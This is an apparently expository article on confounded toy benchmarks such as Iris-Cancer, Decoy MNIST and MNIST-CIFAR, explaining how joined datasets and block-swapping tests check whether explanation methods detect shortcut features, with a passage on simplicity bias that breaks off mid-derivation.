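# Confounded toy benchmarks for testing whether explanation methods find spurious shortcuts

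## How two tasks are joined into one confounded dataset

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes, for example chest X-rays to "tumour" and "no tumour", after training on examples labelled by people. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. Training doesn't specify which part of the input the network should use. If an incidental detail predicts the label, the network can come to depend on it, and will then fail wherever that detail no longer predicts the label. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) recounts a medical case in which a model trained on hospital records learned to associate asthma with a better outlook for pneumonia patients. Asthmatics are in fact at greater risk, but they had received better care on arrival,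 and the outcomes in the records reflected that care as well as the disease.

Explanation methods report what a trained model's output depends on. They are built partly to catch a model's errors before anyone acts on its advice. For example, a doctor who sees asthma listed as a sign of low risk can object. Confounded toy benchmarks test whether the methods are good enough for this. The designer builds a small dataset in which two unrelated features both predict the label, trains a model on it, establishes by experiment which feature the model uses, and checks the explanation against that result.

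### Why ordinary data cannot settle the matter

On ordinary data, nobody knows which features a model uses, so nobody can tell whether an explanation is correct. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on them will learn to use the cross. An explanation that highlights the cross is then correct, but a radiologist would probably rate it as bad because it doesn't highlight the tumour.

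*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates the features that determine the label in the world from the features that affect the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned anything sensible. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, similarly separates plausibility, which is agreement with human judgement, from fidelity, which is agreement with a rationale fixed by how the data was constructed. To test whether an explanation method catches shortcuts, its explanations must be compared with the model's own behaviour. Below, *ground truth* means an independently established fact about which features the model relies on.

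Many researchers have tried to score explanations on internal criteria instead of ground truth, with discouraging results. One common score masks the image with the explanation and measures how much the model's confidence falls, on the theory that a good explanation preserves what matters. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that an explanation marking every pixel as fully important gets the best possible score, because masking with it changes nothing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a survey that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics, and they attribute the instability of many of them to the lack of any outside reference.

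A designer can get an outside reference by writing the model by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models whose reasoning is known in advance. Because these models are not trained, they cannot show what a model learns from an ambiguous dataset. Joining two tasks creates a deliberately ambiguous dataset on which a model can be trained.

### The recipe and the grid

The construction is short:

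1. Take two labelled tasks with the same number of classes, say telling apart two species of flower and telling benign tumours from malignant ones.
2. Match the classes across the tasks by fiat, so that species one goes with benign and species two with malignant.
3. Draw an example from each task, always from matched classes, and put the features of the two examples into one input. The input takes the label they share.
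4. Train a model on these joined inputs.
5. Break the pairing in the test data and see what happens to the model's output.

For the third step on images, *Freeze then Train* (2022) randomly pairs photographs with digits that have the same label and concatenates each pair.

A joined input is x = (a, b) with label y, where a holds the numbers from an example of one task and b holds those from an example of the other. Each of these two sets of input dimensions is a *block*. We write class(a) and class(b) for the classes of the two examples in their original tasks. In a *confounded training set*, class(a) = class(b) = y for every example, or nearly every one. A model can therefore make few or no training errors by computing class(a) and ignoring b, or by computing class(b) and ignoring a. With two classes, there are four possible combinations of class(a) and class(b), and all or nearly all training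 examples fall into the two where the classes match.

| | b comes from class 0 | b comes from class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **a comes from class 0** | agreeing cell: in training, y = 0 | conflict case: absent from training |
| **a comes from class 1** | conflict case: absent from training | agreeing cell: in training, y = 1 |

The *conflict cases* are the inputs whose two blocks point to different labels. They make the dataset useful, because a model that reads a and a model that reads b give the same answer on all other inputs. The designer chooses one block as the *intended feature*, the part the model is supposed to use, and labels the conflict cases by it. The other block is the *shortcut feature*, which predicts the label in training but stops doing so once the designer breaks its link to the label. Nothing in the training data marks which block is intended, and if the blocks agree perfectly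 there, the designer could swap the names without changing any training example.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, use the same grid for any number of classes L. They call the training set "diagonal" because the cells where the cues agree lie on the diagonal of an L-by-L table, which leaves L² − L cells of conflict cases. They also justify the procedure with a small proof. For drawings that vary in colour and shape, a model that classifies every cell correctly by colour is perfect on the diagonal, as is a model that classifies every cell correctly by shape, and no model can do both. Training accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the two kinds of model, but their predictions must differ on the off-diagonal cells.

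A designer can also leave a few conflict cases in the training data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses joined images with correlations of 95%, 99% and 100%. At 95%, about one training image in twenty breaks the pattern. *Freeze then Train* gets finer control by flipping some labels in each source task before pairing the images. Suppose the designer flips 10% of the photograph labels and 5% of the digit labels, then pairs images whose labels match after flipping. With balanced classes, the photograph's true class agrees with the final label in 90% of images and the digit's in 95%, and the two true classes conflict in 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14% of images. The designer can therefore make the shortcut more or less reliable than the intended feature.

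Using the grid to tell which cue a model relies on requires a label for every cue in every test example, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. Joined datasets come with both labels because each half is taken from a task that was already labelled. Getting these labels is the hard part with natural data. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, has to propose candidate cues first and then search for real documents that contain a cue but don't have the label it suggests.

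### Iris-Cancer, and two ways to break a link

Ross and colleagues built Iris-Cancer, the smallest of the standard datasets, from two tables often used to teach statistics. Iris lists flowers of three species, with four measurements of each flower (petal length and width, sepal length and width). Breast Cancer Wisconsin lists tumours, with 30 measurements of the cell nuclei in each sample and a diagnosis of benign or malignant. Ross and colleagues took all 50 flowers from each of two species and the first 50 tumours of each diagnosis. They then joined each flower row to a tumour row, matching each species with one diagnosis. The combined table has 100 rows, 34 feature columns and one binary label.

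In the notation above, a is the tumour block of 30 numbers, which is the intended feature, and b is the flower block of 4 numbers, which is the shortcut. Each class has 50 tumours and 50 flowers, so 2,500 pairs are possible within it, and the dataset uses 50 of them. The dataset uses none of the 5,000 possible pairs that combine a tumour from one class with a flower from the other.

Ross and colleagues broke the link by removing the four flower measurements from the test set. A model that had learned to read tumours should perform about as well as before, and one that had come to depend on flowers should get worse. Deletion is simple, but it never produces a conflict case, in which the test row contains a flower of the wrong species. A network with 34 inputs also needs 34 numbers, so removal has to mean overwriting the four columns with some neutral value, which may never have appeared in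 training. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues raise this difficulty for natural data in general, because removing a feature usually means replacing it, and the replacement can introduce artefacts. A drop in accuracy after deletion is evidence that the model used the flowers, though some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar input.

Ross and colleagues broke the link differently in their second confounded dataset, Decoy MNIST. MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits. Decoy MNIST adds a 4-by-4-pixel grey swatch to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the swatch's shade depends on the digit y. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) gives the shade as 255 − 25y, where 0 is black and 255 is white, so a zero has a white swatch and a nine has a near-black one. In the test images, the shade is random.

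Randomising the swatch's shade keeps the swatch in the image but makes it uninformative. The parts of every test image still look like those in training, and only their combination can be new. If the random shades are drawn evenly from the ten used in training, about nine test images in ten are conflict cases, such as a seven with the swatch of a three. If the model outputs "3" for that image, the swatch is the likely cause, which is evidence that an answer on a flowerless row can't provide.

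A *decorrelated test set* is one in which the shortcut feature carries no information about the label. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) stamps a watermark on every training image of the digit six and on no other digit, then tests on images where 20% carry the watermark regardless of digit. If the ten digits are about equally common, about 18% of the test images are other digits with the watermark and 8% are sixes without it, so about a quarter are conflict cases. The watermark identifies only one class, so a model still has to read the digit to tell the other nine apart, whereas the swatch in Decoy MNIST identifies all ten.

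### Toy Color and MNIST-CIFAR

Toy Color, also by Ross and colleagues, is a simpler example. Its images are 5 pixels by 5 in four possible colours, and the label follows two rules. In class 1, the four corner pixels all have the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither holds. Either rule alone gives perfect accuracy. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists Toy Color among the "decoy" datasets and describes its colour patches as shortcuts, but both rules are valid in the dataset as built. Ross and colleagues included both to see which one a network would learn and whether they could make it use the other. The two rules involve 7 of the 25 pixels. The other 18 have no bearing on the label, so an explanation of an accurate model that marks them as relevant is wrong, whichever rule the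 model learned.

MNIST-CIFAR uses images of more realistic difficulty. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked handwritten digits from MNIST on top of photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. Images in one class show a 0 above an automobile, and images in the other show a 1 above a truck. To match the photographs, they padded each digit with black to 32 by 32 pixels and copied it into all three colour channels. Each stacked image measures 3 × 64 × 32, for a total of 6,144 values, half from the digit and half from the photograph. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

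MNIST-CIFAR deliberately pairs an easy task, telling a zero from a one, with a harder one, telling a car from a truck. Either distinction predicts the label, and Shah and colleagues built the dataset to see whether networks use the easier distinction or the harder one. To break the link between the two halves of a test image, they keep its label and one half, and replace the other half with one drawn at random from the whole dataset, regardless of class. With two balanced classes, half of the resulting images are conflict cases. Either half can be replaced this way, so the designer need not decide beforehand which one is the shortcut.

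Later work usually calls stacked images of this kind Dominoes. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with the photograph above the digit to test a method for making classifiers more robust. *Last Layer Re-Training* keeps zeros and ones in the top half and varies the bottom half, using sevens and nines, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks.

### What joining gains over an overlay

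In many confounded datasets, the shortcut and the intended feature overlap instead of sitting side by side. Waterbirds, which Yazdan Parast and colleagues also use, pastes cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water so that waterbirds mostly appear over water. The same two-by-two grid applies, with bird type on one axis and background on the other. But the bird covers part of the background, and its outline changes from image to image. Scoring an explanation therefore requires a mask of the bird for every image, and the pixels along the bird's edge belong to both features.

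In a joined dataset, the blocks are disjoint sets of input dimensions, and in Iris-Cancer and MNIST-CIFAR these sets are the same for every example. Evaluators can score an explanation by adding up the importance it assigns to each block. The block sizes also give a baseline for chance. An explanation that spread importance evenly across the inputs would put half of it on the digit half of an MNIST-CIFAR image, 4/34 or about 12% on the Iris features in Iris-Cancer, and 16/784 or about 2% on the swatch in Decoy MNIST.

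Some overlays also keep the shortcut largely separate from the features that a person would use to classify the image. Decoy MNIST places a swatch in a corner, where the digits rarely reach. The corner varies, but the designer knows which one is used in each image. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) adds coloured or plain squares to pictures of animals and triangles without covering the parts that a person would use to classify them, though a square may lie right beside those parts. By contrast, *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) joins a photograph to a digit or a garment and tints the lower half red or green in line with the label. A heat map that highlights the lower half cannot show whether the model responds to the shape or to the tint.

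Knowing where each feature is does not show which feature the model relies on. An explanation of an MNIST-CIFAR model that marks the photograph can be judged right or wrong only after someone has changed the blocks and observed the output. The explanation can then be called a *miss* if it leaves out a feature the model relies on, or a *false alarm* if it marks a feature the model does not rely on.

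### The explanation methods under test

Researchers have tried several types of explanation methods on such data. The most common type, *feature attribution*, scores each input dimension by its importance to one particular output. Input gradients, LIME and saliency maps are examples. Concept-based methods describe the output in terms of larger ideas, and influence methods point to training examples.

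**Input gradients.** A neural network is differentiable, so we can compute how fast its output changes as each input number changes. The input gradient is the list of these rates, with 34 entries for a row of Iris-Cancer and 784 for an image in Decoy MNIST. Large values of either sign mark the dimensions to which the output is most sensitive at that point. Computing the whole list takes about as much computation as making one prediction. The weakness of input gradients is that they shrink when the model is confident. The simplest classifier predicts a probability p = σ(w·x), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and its gradient is p(1 − p)w. The weights w are fixed, but the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Ross and colleagues therefore often use the gradient of the logarithm of the probability, which is steadier away from the boundary between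 classes, and they display only the dimensions whose gradient is at least about two thirds as large as the largest.

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the inside of the model. For an image, it cuts the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with random patches blanked out, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a small linear formula that predicts the model's output from which patches were present, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The patches with the largest coefficients are the explanation. For a table such as Iris-Cancer, LIME perturbs the measurements instead, and for text it removes words. The user has to choose in advance how many features LIME may report, and two runs can differ because the copies are a random sample. LIME is also much slower than input gradients. On a laptop, with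 no attempt at optimisation, Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds for a LIME explanation of a Decoy MNIST image and 0.000045 seconds for an input gradient.

A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a heat map over an image. An input gradient can serve as one, but the best-known saliency maps are class attribution maps, of which Grad-CAM is the usual example. They apply to convolutional networks, which process an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces a stack of small grids, or channels, that respond to different patterns at different places. Grad-CAM gives each channel k a weight w_k, equal to the average gradient of the class's score with respect to that channel, then adds the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero. Domeniconi and colleagues write this map as ReLU(Σ w_k A_k), where A_k is the grid for channel k and ReLU sets negatives to zero. Grad-CAM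 then stretches the map to the size of the image. Because it normally uses the last convolutional layer, the map is coarse, with 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. At 7 by 7, each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, which is larger than an MNIST digit. The same reduction would turn an MNIST-CIFAR image into a map of two cells, one for each block, so stacking suits coarse maps much better than a swatch in a corner does.

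Concept-based explanation methods report on ideas such as "stripes" or "wheels" instead of pixels, which is closer to how people describe pictures. A common version records the activity of an inner layer of the network on two sets of images, one that shows the concept and one that does not. Training a linear classifier to separate the two sets gives a direction in activity space, called a concept activation vector. The method then measures how the model's output changes as the activity moves along that direction. For MNIST-CIFAR, one could build a "digit one" direction and a "truck" direction and compare them. In most versions somebody has to supply the concept first, which is a serious limitation unless the shortcut is already known, as it is when the designer planted it.

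Influence methods rank training examples by how much each one affected the model's output on a given input. The direct way to measure this is to delete one example, retrain and see how far the output moves, but repeating that for 50,000 images is rarely practical. Influence methods instead estimate the effect from gradients, roughly by checking whether a training step on the example would raise or lower the error on the input. The ranking doesn't mark any features, so the reader has to work out what the top examples have in common. On a confounded training set, that can be impossible for an agreeing input. If the input is a one above a truck and the list is full of ones above trucks, either half could be responsible. A conflict case is more informative. If the input is a zero above a truck, every training image shares at most one half's class with it, so a list headed by zeros above automobiles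 would point to the digit.

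## How to measure which part of the input a model relies on

A model's *reliance* on a block is how much the model's output changes when that block changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. If changing the swatch in a Decoy MNIST image never alters the output, the model does not rely on the swatch for that image. Measuring reliance requires running the model but not looking inside it. Let s(a, b) be the score from which the model derives its answer. Its reliance on b for one input is the typical size of s(a, b′) − s(a, b), where b′ is the same block taken from another example. Averaging over inputs gives the reliance for a whole dataset, but the average can mislead about a single input, because a model may use the swatch for badly written digits and ignore it for clear ones. Feature attributions describe one output at a time, so an evaluator often needs the reliance for a single input.

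In a confounded training set, both blocks predict the label, but a model may still ignore one of them, so a block's correlation with the label doesn't show whether the model relies on it. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define "model reliance" for one fixed model and stress that equally accurate models can rely on a variable to very different degrees. Two networks trained on the same joined data from different random starting weights may differ in this way, so the evaluator has to measure reliance in the network whose explanations are being tested.

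This rules out the common procedure of training a second model without the variable and comparing the two models' errors. Fisher and colleagues object that this comparison describes the training algorithm rather than either model, because it involves two models. An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how badly the procedure can mislead. In their synthetic data, one input number predicts the label with 95% accuracy by a single threshold. Each of the others predicts it perfectly, but only through seven alternating bands of values. Networks trained on all the numbers relied on the simple one alone and reached about 95% on test data. Networks trained without it reached 100%, so the comparison would suggest that the simple number is harmful and would miss the first networks' complete reliance on it.

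Test accuracy is a poor guide to which cue a model relies on when the test data still carry the confound. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, trained small networks to name one of four shapes in images whose textures also predicted the answer. One convolutional network scored 89.4% on test images that kept the match between shape and texture. On conflict cases, where the texture indicated a different class from the shape, it named the right shape 5.6% of the time and gave the texture's class 87.9% of the time. Another network, first trained on shapes with random textures, scored 87.7% with the match intact and 81.2% on conflict cases. The two networks therefore differed by less than two points on the ordinary test but by more than 75 on conflict cases.

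### Randomised accuracy and the two-sided check

Shah and colleagues measure reliance with what they call S-randomised accuracy, where S is any set of input dimensions. It is the model's accuracy after the swap they use on MNIST-CIFAR: the values in S come from a second example drawn independently, and everything else, including the label, stays with the first. When S is block b, this gives

accuracy with b redrawn = P[f(a, b′) = y],

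where f is the predicted class, a and y come from the first example, and b′ comes from the second. The new b′ is an ordinary value of its block, but it carries no information about y. A model that relies only on b can therefore do no better than chance, which is 50% for two balanced classes.

The evaluator can shuffle block b across the test rows or, like Fisher and colleagues, give each row the block b values of every other row in turn. A test set of 33 rows, a third of the Iris-Cancer table, gives 33 × 32 = 1,056 swapped rows, so even a very small test set yields a fairly stable average. Fisher and colleagues divide the model's error after the swap by its error before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that swapping the block doubles the error. On perfectly confounded data the original error may be zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. The difference between the two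 errors, which they offer as an alternative, works better in that case.

To show that a model relies *exclusively* on S, Shah and colleagues require that randomising S brings accuracy down to chance and that randomising everything except S leaves accuracy unchanged. Their networks for the banded data met both conditions. Randomising the simple number reduced test accuracy from about 95% to 49.8%, and the networks were invariant to all the banded numbers.

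A model's accuracy can stay the same when a feature is randomised, even if its output depends on that feature. Suppose a model adds +3 or −3 for the flower to +1 or −1 for the tumour and answers by the sign of the sum. The flower always decides the sign, so swapping tumours never changes the answer, but it does change the score, for example from 4 to 2, and with it the model's confidence. To detect this, Shah and colleagues also compare the distribution of scores, and how well the scores rank one class above the other, before and after randomising. The distribution can stay the same even when individual scores change, so comparing scores input by input would be a stricter test.

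### From an accuracy to a share of inputs

Many benchmarks report only an accuracy on decorrelated data, and it takes a little arithmetic to see what that implies. Suppose a model follows the shortcut on a share r of inputs, regardless of their class, and answers correctly on the rest. With two balanced classes, the shortcut in a decorrelated test set is right half the time, so

accuracy = r × ½ + (1 − r) × 1 = 1 − r/2.

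On conflict cases the shortcut is always wrong, so accuracy is 1 − r. A model with r = 0.4 scores 80% on the decorrelated set and 60% on conflict cases. The 80% makes the model look better than it is, because even a model that doesn't use the intended feature scores 50% on the decorrelated set.

For Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues give enough numbers for an estimate. Their network scored 96% on the standard MNIST test set. Trained on Decoy MNIST, the same architecture reached 99.6% on the training images and 55% on test images with random swatches. If the random shades are spread evenly, a swatch points to the right digit one time in ten. If the network also reads digits as well as the standard one whenever it doesn't follow the swatch, then

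0.1r + 0.96(1 − r) = 0.55,

which gives r = 0.41/0.86, or about 0.48. On this reading, the network followed the swatch on roughly half of the test images.

The estimate depends heavily on the 96%. A network that could rely on swatches may have learned to read digits less well. If it read them with only 80% accuracy, the same score of 55% would give r = 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36. It is safer to record whether the answer on each conflict case matches the intended feature, the shortcut or neither. Park and colleagues did this for digits drawn in class-specific textures. A small attention-based network, pretrained with textures that matched the digits perfectly, answered by the digit on 48.0% of conflict cases, by the texture on 40.1% and by neither on about 12%. An evaluator who had only the 48% and attributed every error to the shortcut would put r at 0.52.

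The counts for each cue also need to be reported separately. Researchers studying shape and texture often report shape answers as a fraction of all answers that match either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers, which barely responds to either cue, gets the same fraction as a model with 80% and 20%.

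A deeper problem with r is that it is based on the assumption that the model switches between two rules, using the swatch for some images and the digit for others. A network could instead add up both cues. For example, in a two-class version of Decoy MNIST, the digit might contribute evidence for its own class with a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, while the swatch always contributes 0.48 for its class. The network picks the class with the larger total. On conflict cases, it follows the swatch whenever the digit's strength is below 0.48, so it scores 52% there and 76% on a decorrelated test set. A switching model with r = 0.48 gets the same scores.

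The two models still call for different explanations. In the adding model, the swatch changes the score for every image, even where the digit outweighs it. In the switching model, the swatch has no effect on images where the model uses the digit. An explanation that marks the swatch on a clearly written digit would therefore be right about the first model but wrong about the second. To tell which model they have, evaluators can keep the digit fixed, run the image with each of the ten shades, and see whether the scores change. That takes ten runs per image, which is little compute for networks of this size. Mixtures of some kind do occur in practice. When Ross and colleagues pushed a Toy Color model from one rule towards the other, it learned a hybrid of both over a wide range of settings.

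### Removing a block and swapping it

Ross and colleagues' network averaged 92% test accuracy on Iris-Cancer over 350 random splits, each using two thirds of the data for training and one third for testing. When they removed the four flower columns from the test rows, the average fell to 81% and varied more from split to split. They concluded that the model had learned to depend on the flower columns. An 11-point fall over so many splits supports that conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence of how strongly the model depends on them.

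One reason is that removal can hide reliance. The network described earlier adds a swatch contribution of 0.48 to a variable digit contribution. If the evaluator blanks the swatch so that it contributes exactly zero, the digit alone decides every image and accuracy is 100%, the same as on the confounded data. Swapping in random swatches lowers accuracy to 76%. Swapping tests how far a wrong shortcut can mislead the model, which is the usual worry about shortcuts, whereas removal tests how well the model performs without the shortcut. If the Iris-Cancer network also adds up its cues, the 11-point fall may understate its reliance on flowers.

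Removing an input can also lower a model's performance for reasons unrelated to reliance, because the model may respond to the replacement value. For instance, filling raw petal lengths with zeros would make every flower look like an extreme case of the shorter-petalled species and could push every row towards one diagnosis. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out square patches of photographs. As they removed patches, the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. The researchers also compared four explanations, one of them random, by blacking out the patches each ranked highest. All four changed the network's predictions at about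 the same rate, so an evaluator relying on this test could not have distinguished a good explanation from a random one.

The bias can favour one class systematically. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain-scan classifier that changes its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" when they mask irrelevant regions and leave the tumour in view. They also test tables, including breast-cancer measurements in which they filled missing columns with the column's mean. They correct the bias by fitting a small linear adjustment to the model's outputs, so that its answers on masked inputs agree with its answers on the originals. This may help a method such as LIME, which depends on masking, but it is risky for measuring reliance, because some of the disagreement may be the effect the evaluator wants to measure. Jain and colleagues reduced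 the bias in ResNets by retraining them on images with missing patches, which again yields a different model. They had more success with vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and can leave some out.

Comparing a model's reliance on two features by removing each in turn is also difficult because the loss of accuracy depends on the removal method as well as on the model. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape by shuffling the patches of an image and texture by smoothing away fine detail. A standard ResNet-50 kept 28% of its original accuracy when they shuffled small patches and 80% when they smoothed the texture, so they concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*,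 reply that the shuffling may have destroyed more information than the smoothing. They estimate the damage as 1 − J(altered)/J(clean), where J is the spread between classes divided by the spread within them, measured on a fixed set of handcrafted image features. At equal estimated damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting shape, which reverses the earlier conclusion. However, they also replaced the patch shuffling with a smoother distortion, so matching the damage may not account for the whole reversal.

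Swapping avoids most of this in a joined dataset, because the model receives only real flowers and digits. Redrawing either block also removes all of that block's information about the label, so the evaluator can compare the loss from redrawing block a with the loss from redrawing block b.

Swapping creates conflict cases, which the model may never have seen in training, so part of a fall in accuracy could come from the novelty of the combination. A simple control is to redraw a block from other examples of the *same* class. Iris-Cancer uses only 50 of the 2,500 possible pairs in each class, so nearly all of these swaps are also new to the model, but the two blocks still agree. If accuracy holds up under same-class swaps and drops under unrestricted ones, novelty alone is an unlikely explanation. The control can't rule out a model that reacts specifically to disagreement between the blocks,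 though such a model would be relying on both.

The same-class swap can serve only as a control. Fisher and colleagues describe a conditional version of their measure, which captures reliance on the information a variable adds beyond the other variables. This is often sensible for ordinary correlated data because it avoids implausible combinations. But in perfectly confounded data, the flower's species can be inferred with certainty from the tumour. A conditional swap would therefore exchange flowers only within a species, and a model that used only the species would be measured as not relying on flowers at all.

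### When either block would be enough

It is hardest to tell which block the model relies on when both blocks agree, as they do on ordinary inputs. Either block may be enough for the model to reach its answer, in which case changing only one doesn't change the answer. With two classes, training determines the model's answer in the two cells of the grid where the blocks agree, but not in the two where they conflict, so only four rules based on the blocks' classes fit the training data perfectly.

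| Rule | Answer when a is 0 and b is 1 | Answer when a is 1 and b is 0 | Accuracy with b redrawn | Accuracy with a redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a | 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Follow b | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Answer 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Answer 1 if either is 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 75% |

A model that answers 1 only if both blocks are 1 will answer 0 when both blocks come from class 0. Replacing either a or b alone with an example from class 1 leaves the answer at 0, while replacing both changes it to 1. Judged by the predicted class, the model relies on neither block for this input, although its answer depends on the two together. When both blocks come from class 1, replacing either one with an example from class 0 changes the answer. The 75% in the table doesn't show this difference, and a model that switches at random between following a and following b also gets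 75% on both measures.

The remedy is to record the model's output for four versions of the input: the original, one with block a replaced, one with block b replaced, and one with both replaced. If the answer changes only when both are replaced, the ground truth is that either block suffices. Marking a or marking b should then not count as a false alarm, and an explanation clearly misses only if it leaves out both.

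A model's score often shows that it relies on a block when its predicted class does not. Suppose the model adds +1 for each class 1 block and −1 for each class 0 block, subtracts 1, and answers 1 when the total is positive. With two class 0 blocks, the total is −3. Replacing either with a class 1 block raises it to −1, and replacing both raises it to +1. The answer stays at 0 after a single replacement, but the change in the score shows that each block contributes. This fails for some models. If a model uses the larger of two contributions and both are equal, replacing one block with one that contributes less doesn't change the score, so both must be replaced to detect the reliance.

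Conflict cases avoid the problem, at least for the predicted class. Suppose the model is always right when the blocks agree, and it predicts 0 when a is from class 0 and b is from class 1. Replacing a with a class 1 example makes both blocks class 1, so the prediction must change to 1. Replacing b with a class 0 example makes both blocks class 0, so the prediction must stay at 0. In every conflict case, only replacing the block whose class matches the original prediction changes the prediction. This makes conflict cases the best inputs for scoring an explanation as right or wrong.

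Conflict tests still don't show everything about how a model handles inputs whose cues agree. Burgert and colleagues argue that a model may rely heavily on a feature in ordinary images even if it follows another cue when the two conflict, and Jiang and colleagues draw the same distinction. Park and colleagues' results support this. They overlaid textures on photographs of ten kinds of object and trained simple classifiers on seven fixed representations of the images. When the texture matched the object in three quarters of the training images, the classifiers gave the object's class on 44.9% of conflict cases and the texture's class on 29.3%. When the object was degraded until the image was almost all texture, these classifiers gave the texture's class 48.0% of the time, compared with 10.7%, close to chance, for classifiers trained on textures that matched the object only at chance level.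 Degrading the object is a form of removal and has the same faults, but the gap between 48.0% and 10.7% is too large to dismiss. An explanation that marked the texture on an ordinary image could therefore be correct for these classifiers, even though they choose the object more often than the texture when the two conflict.

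## Why models prefer one feature over another

The designer of a confounded dataset chooses which features predict the label, but which of them a model relies on depends on training. Suppose a designer builds MNIST-CIFAR to test whether explanations identify models that use a shortcut, and treats the photograph as the shortcut. Ordinary training would leave the designer with no models to test, because networks trained that way on this dataset use the digit. Designers therefore need to predict which feature a model will use, or know how to make it use a different one.

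Researchers usually predict that networks learn the simpler feature, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. This prediction is circular if "simple" just means "whatever networks learn", so it needs a separate definition of simplicity.

### Counting linear pieces

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. Their synthetic data consist of single-number features, called blocks, whose pieces are easy to count. Each block completely determines the label. In a *linear block*, one class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a *k-slab block*, the classes occupy k alternating bands along the line. With three slabs, one class sits in the middle and the other on both sides, so separating them takes two cuts.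 Five slabs take four cuts, and seven take six.

The definition is hard to apply to photographs, since counting the pieces needed to tell cars from trucks isn't practical. Shah and colleagues treat the digits in MNIST-CIFAR like a linear block and the photographs like a slab block, which is reasonable but only an analogy.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measure a feature's complexity by how long gradient-based training takes to learn it. Their main example is parity, the product of d inputs that are each +1 or −1, whose learning time grows exponentially with d. This measure applies to any feature a network can learn. It defines simplicity by how networks behave, but it can still predict which of two features a model will prefer, because a designer can time each one separately before combining them.

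### A theorem for one small case

Shah and colleagues prove that simplicity bias occurs in a small case. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d coordinates:

- x₁ = y, which is a linear block.
- x₂ = 0 when y = −1, and +1 or −1 at random when y = +1, which is a 3-slab block.
- x₃ to x_d are random noise from a normal distribution.

The network has one hidden layer of k units and computes f(x) = Σ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x). The output weights vⱼ are fixed at ±1/√k, and training adjusts only the hidden weights wⱼ, which start small and random. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero when an example is classified correctly with a margin of at least 1. The theorem also requires at least on the order of d² training examples, a fresh batch at every step, and d to be large relative to √k log k.

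Under these conditions, the network almost certainly reaches very low test error within a bounded number of training steps. Each hidden unit's weight on x₁ has magnitude about 2/√k, while its weight on x₂ is at most on the order of 1/(√(dk) log d). The ratio grows at least as fast as √d, so when the network has many inputs, it relies almost entirely on the linear coordinate.

The proof tracks the average update to each weight during training. While every example has a margin below 1, the update to a unit's weight for coordinate i is proportional to the average of y·xᵢ, counting only the examples that activate the unit. For the linear coordinate, y·x₁ is always 1, so all of these examples move the weight in the same direction. About half the examples activate the unit, so with step size η the weight moves by about ηvⱼ/2 per step.

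For the slab coordinate, y·x₂ is 0 in the negative class and is +1 as often as −1 in the positive class. These pushes cancel unless the unit is active more often on one side of the slab than on the other. The average is

¼ [Φ((w₁ + w₂)/‖w̄‖) − Φ((w₁ − w₂)/‖w̄‖)],

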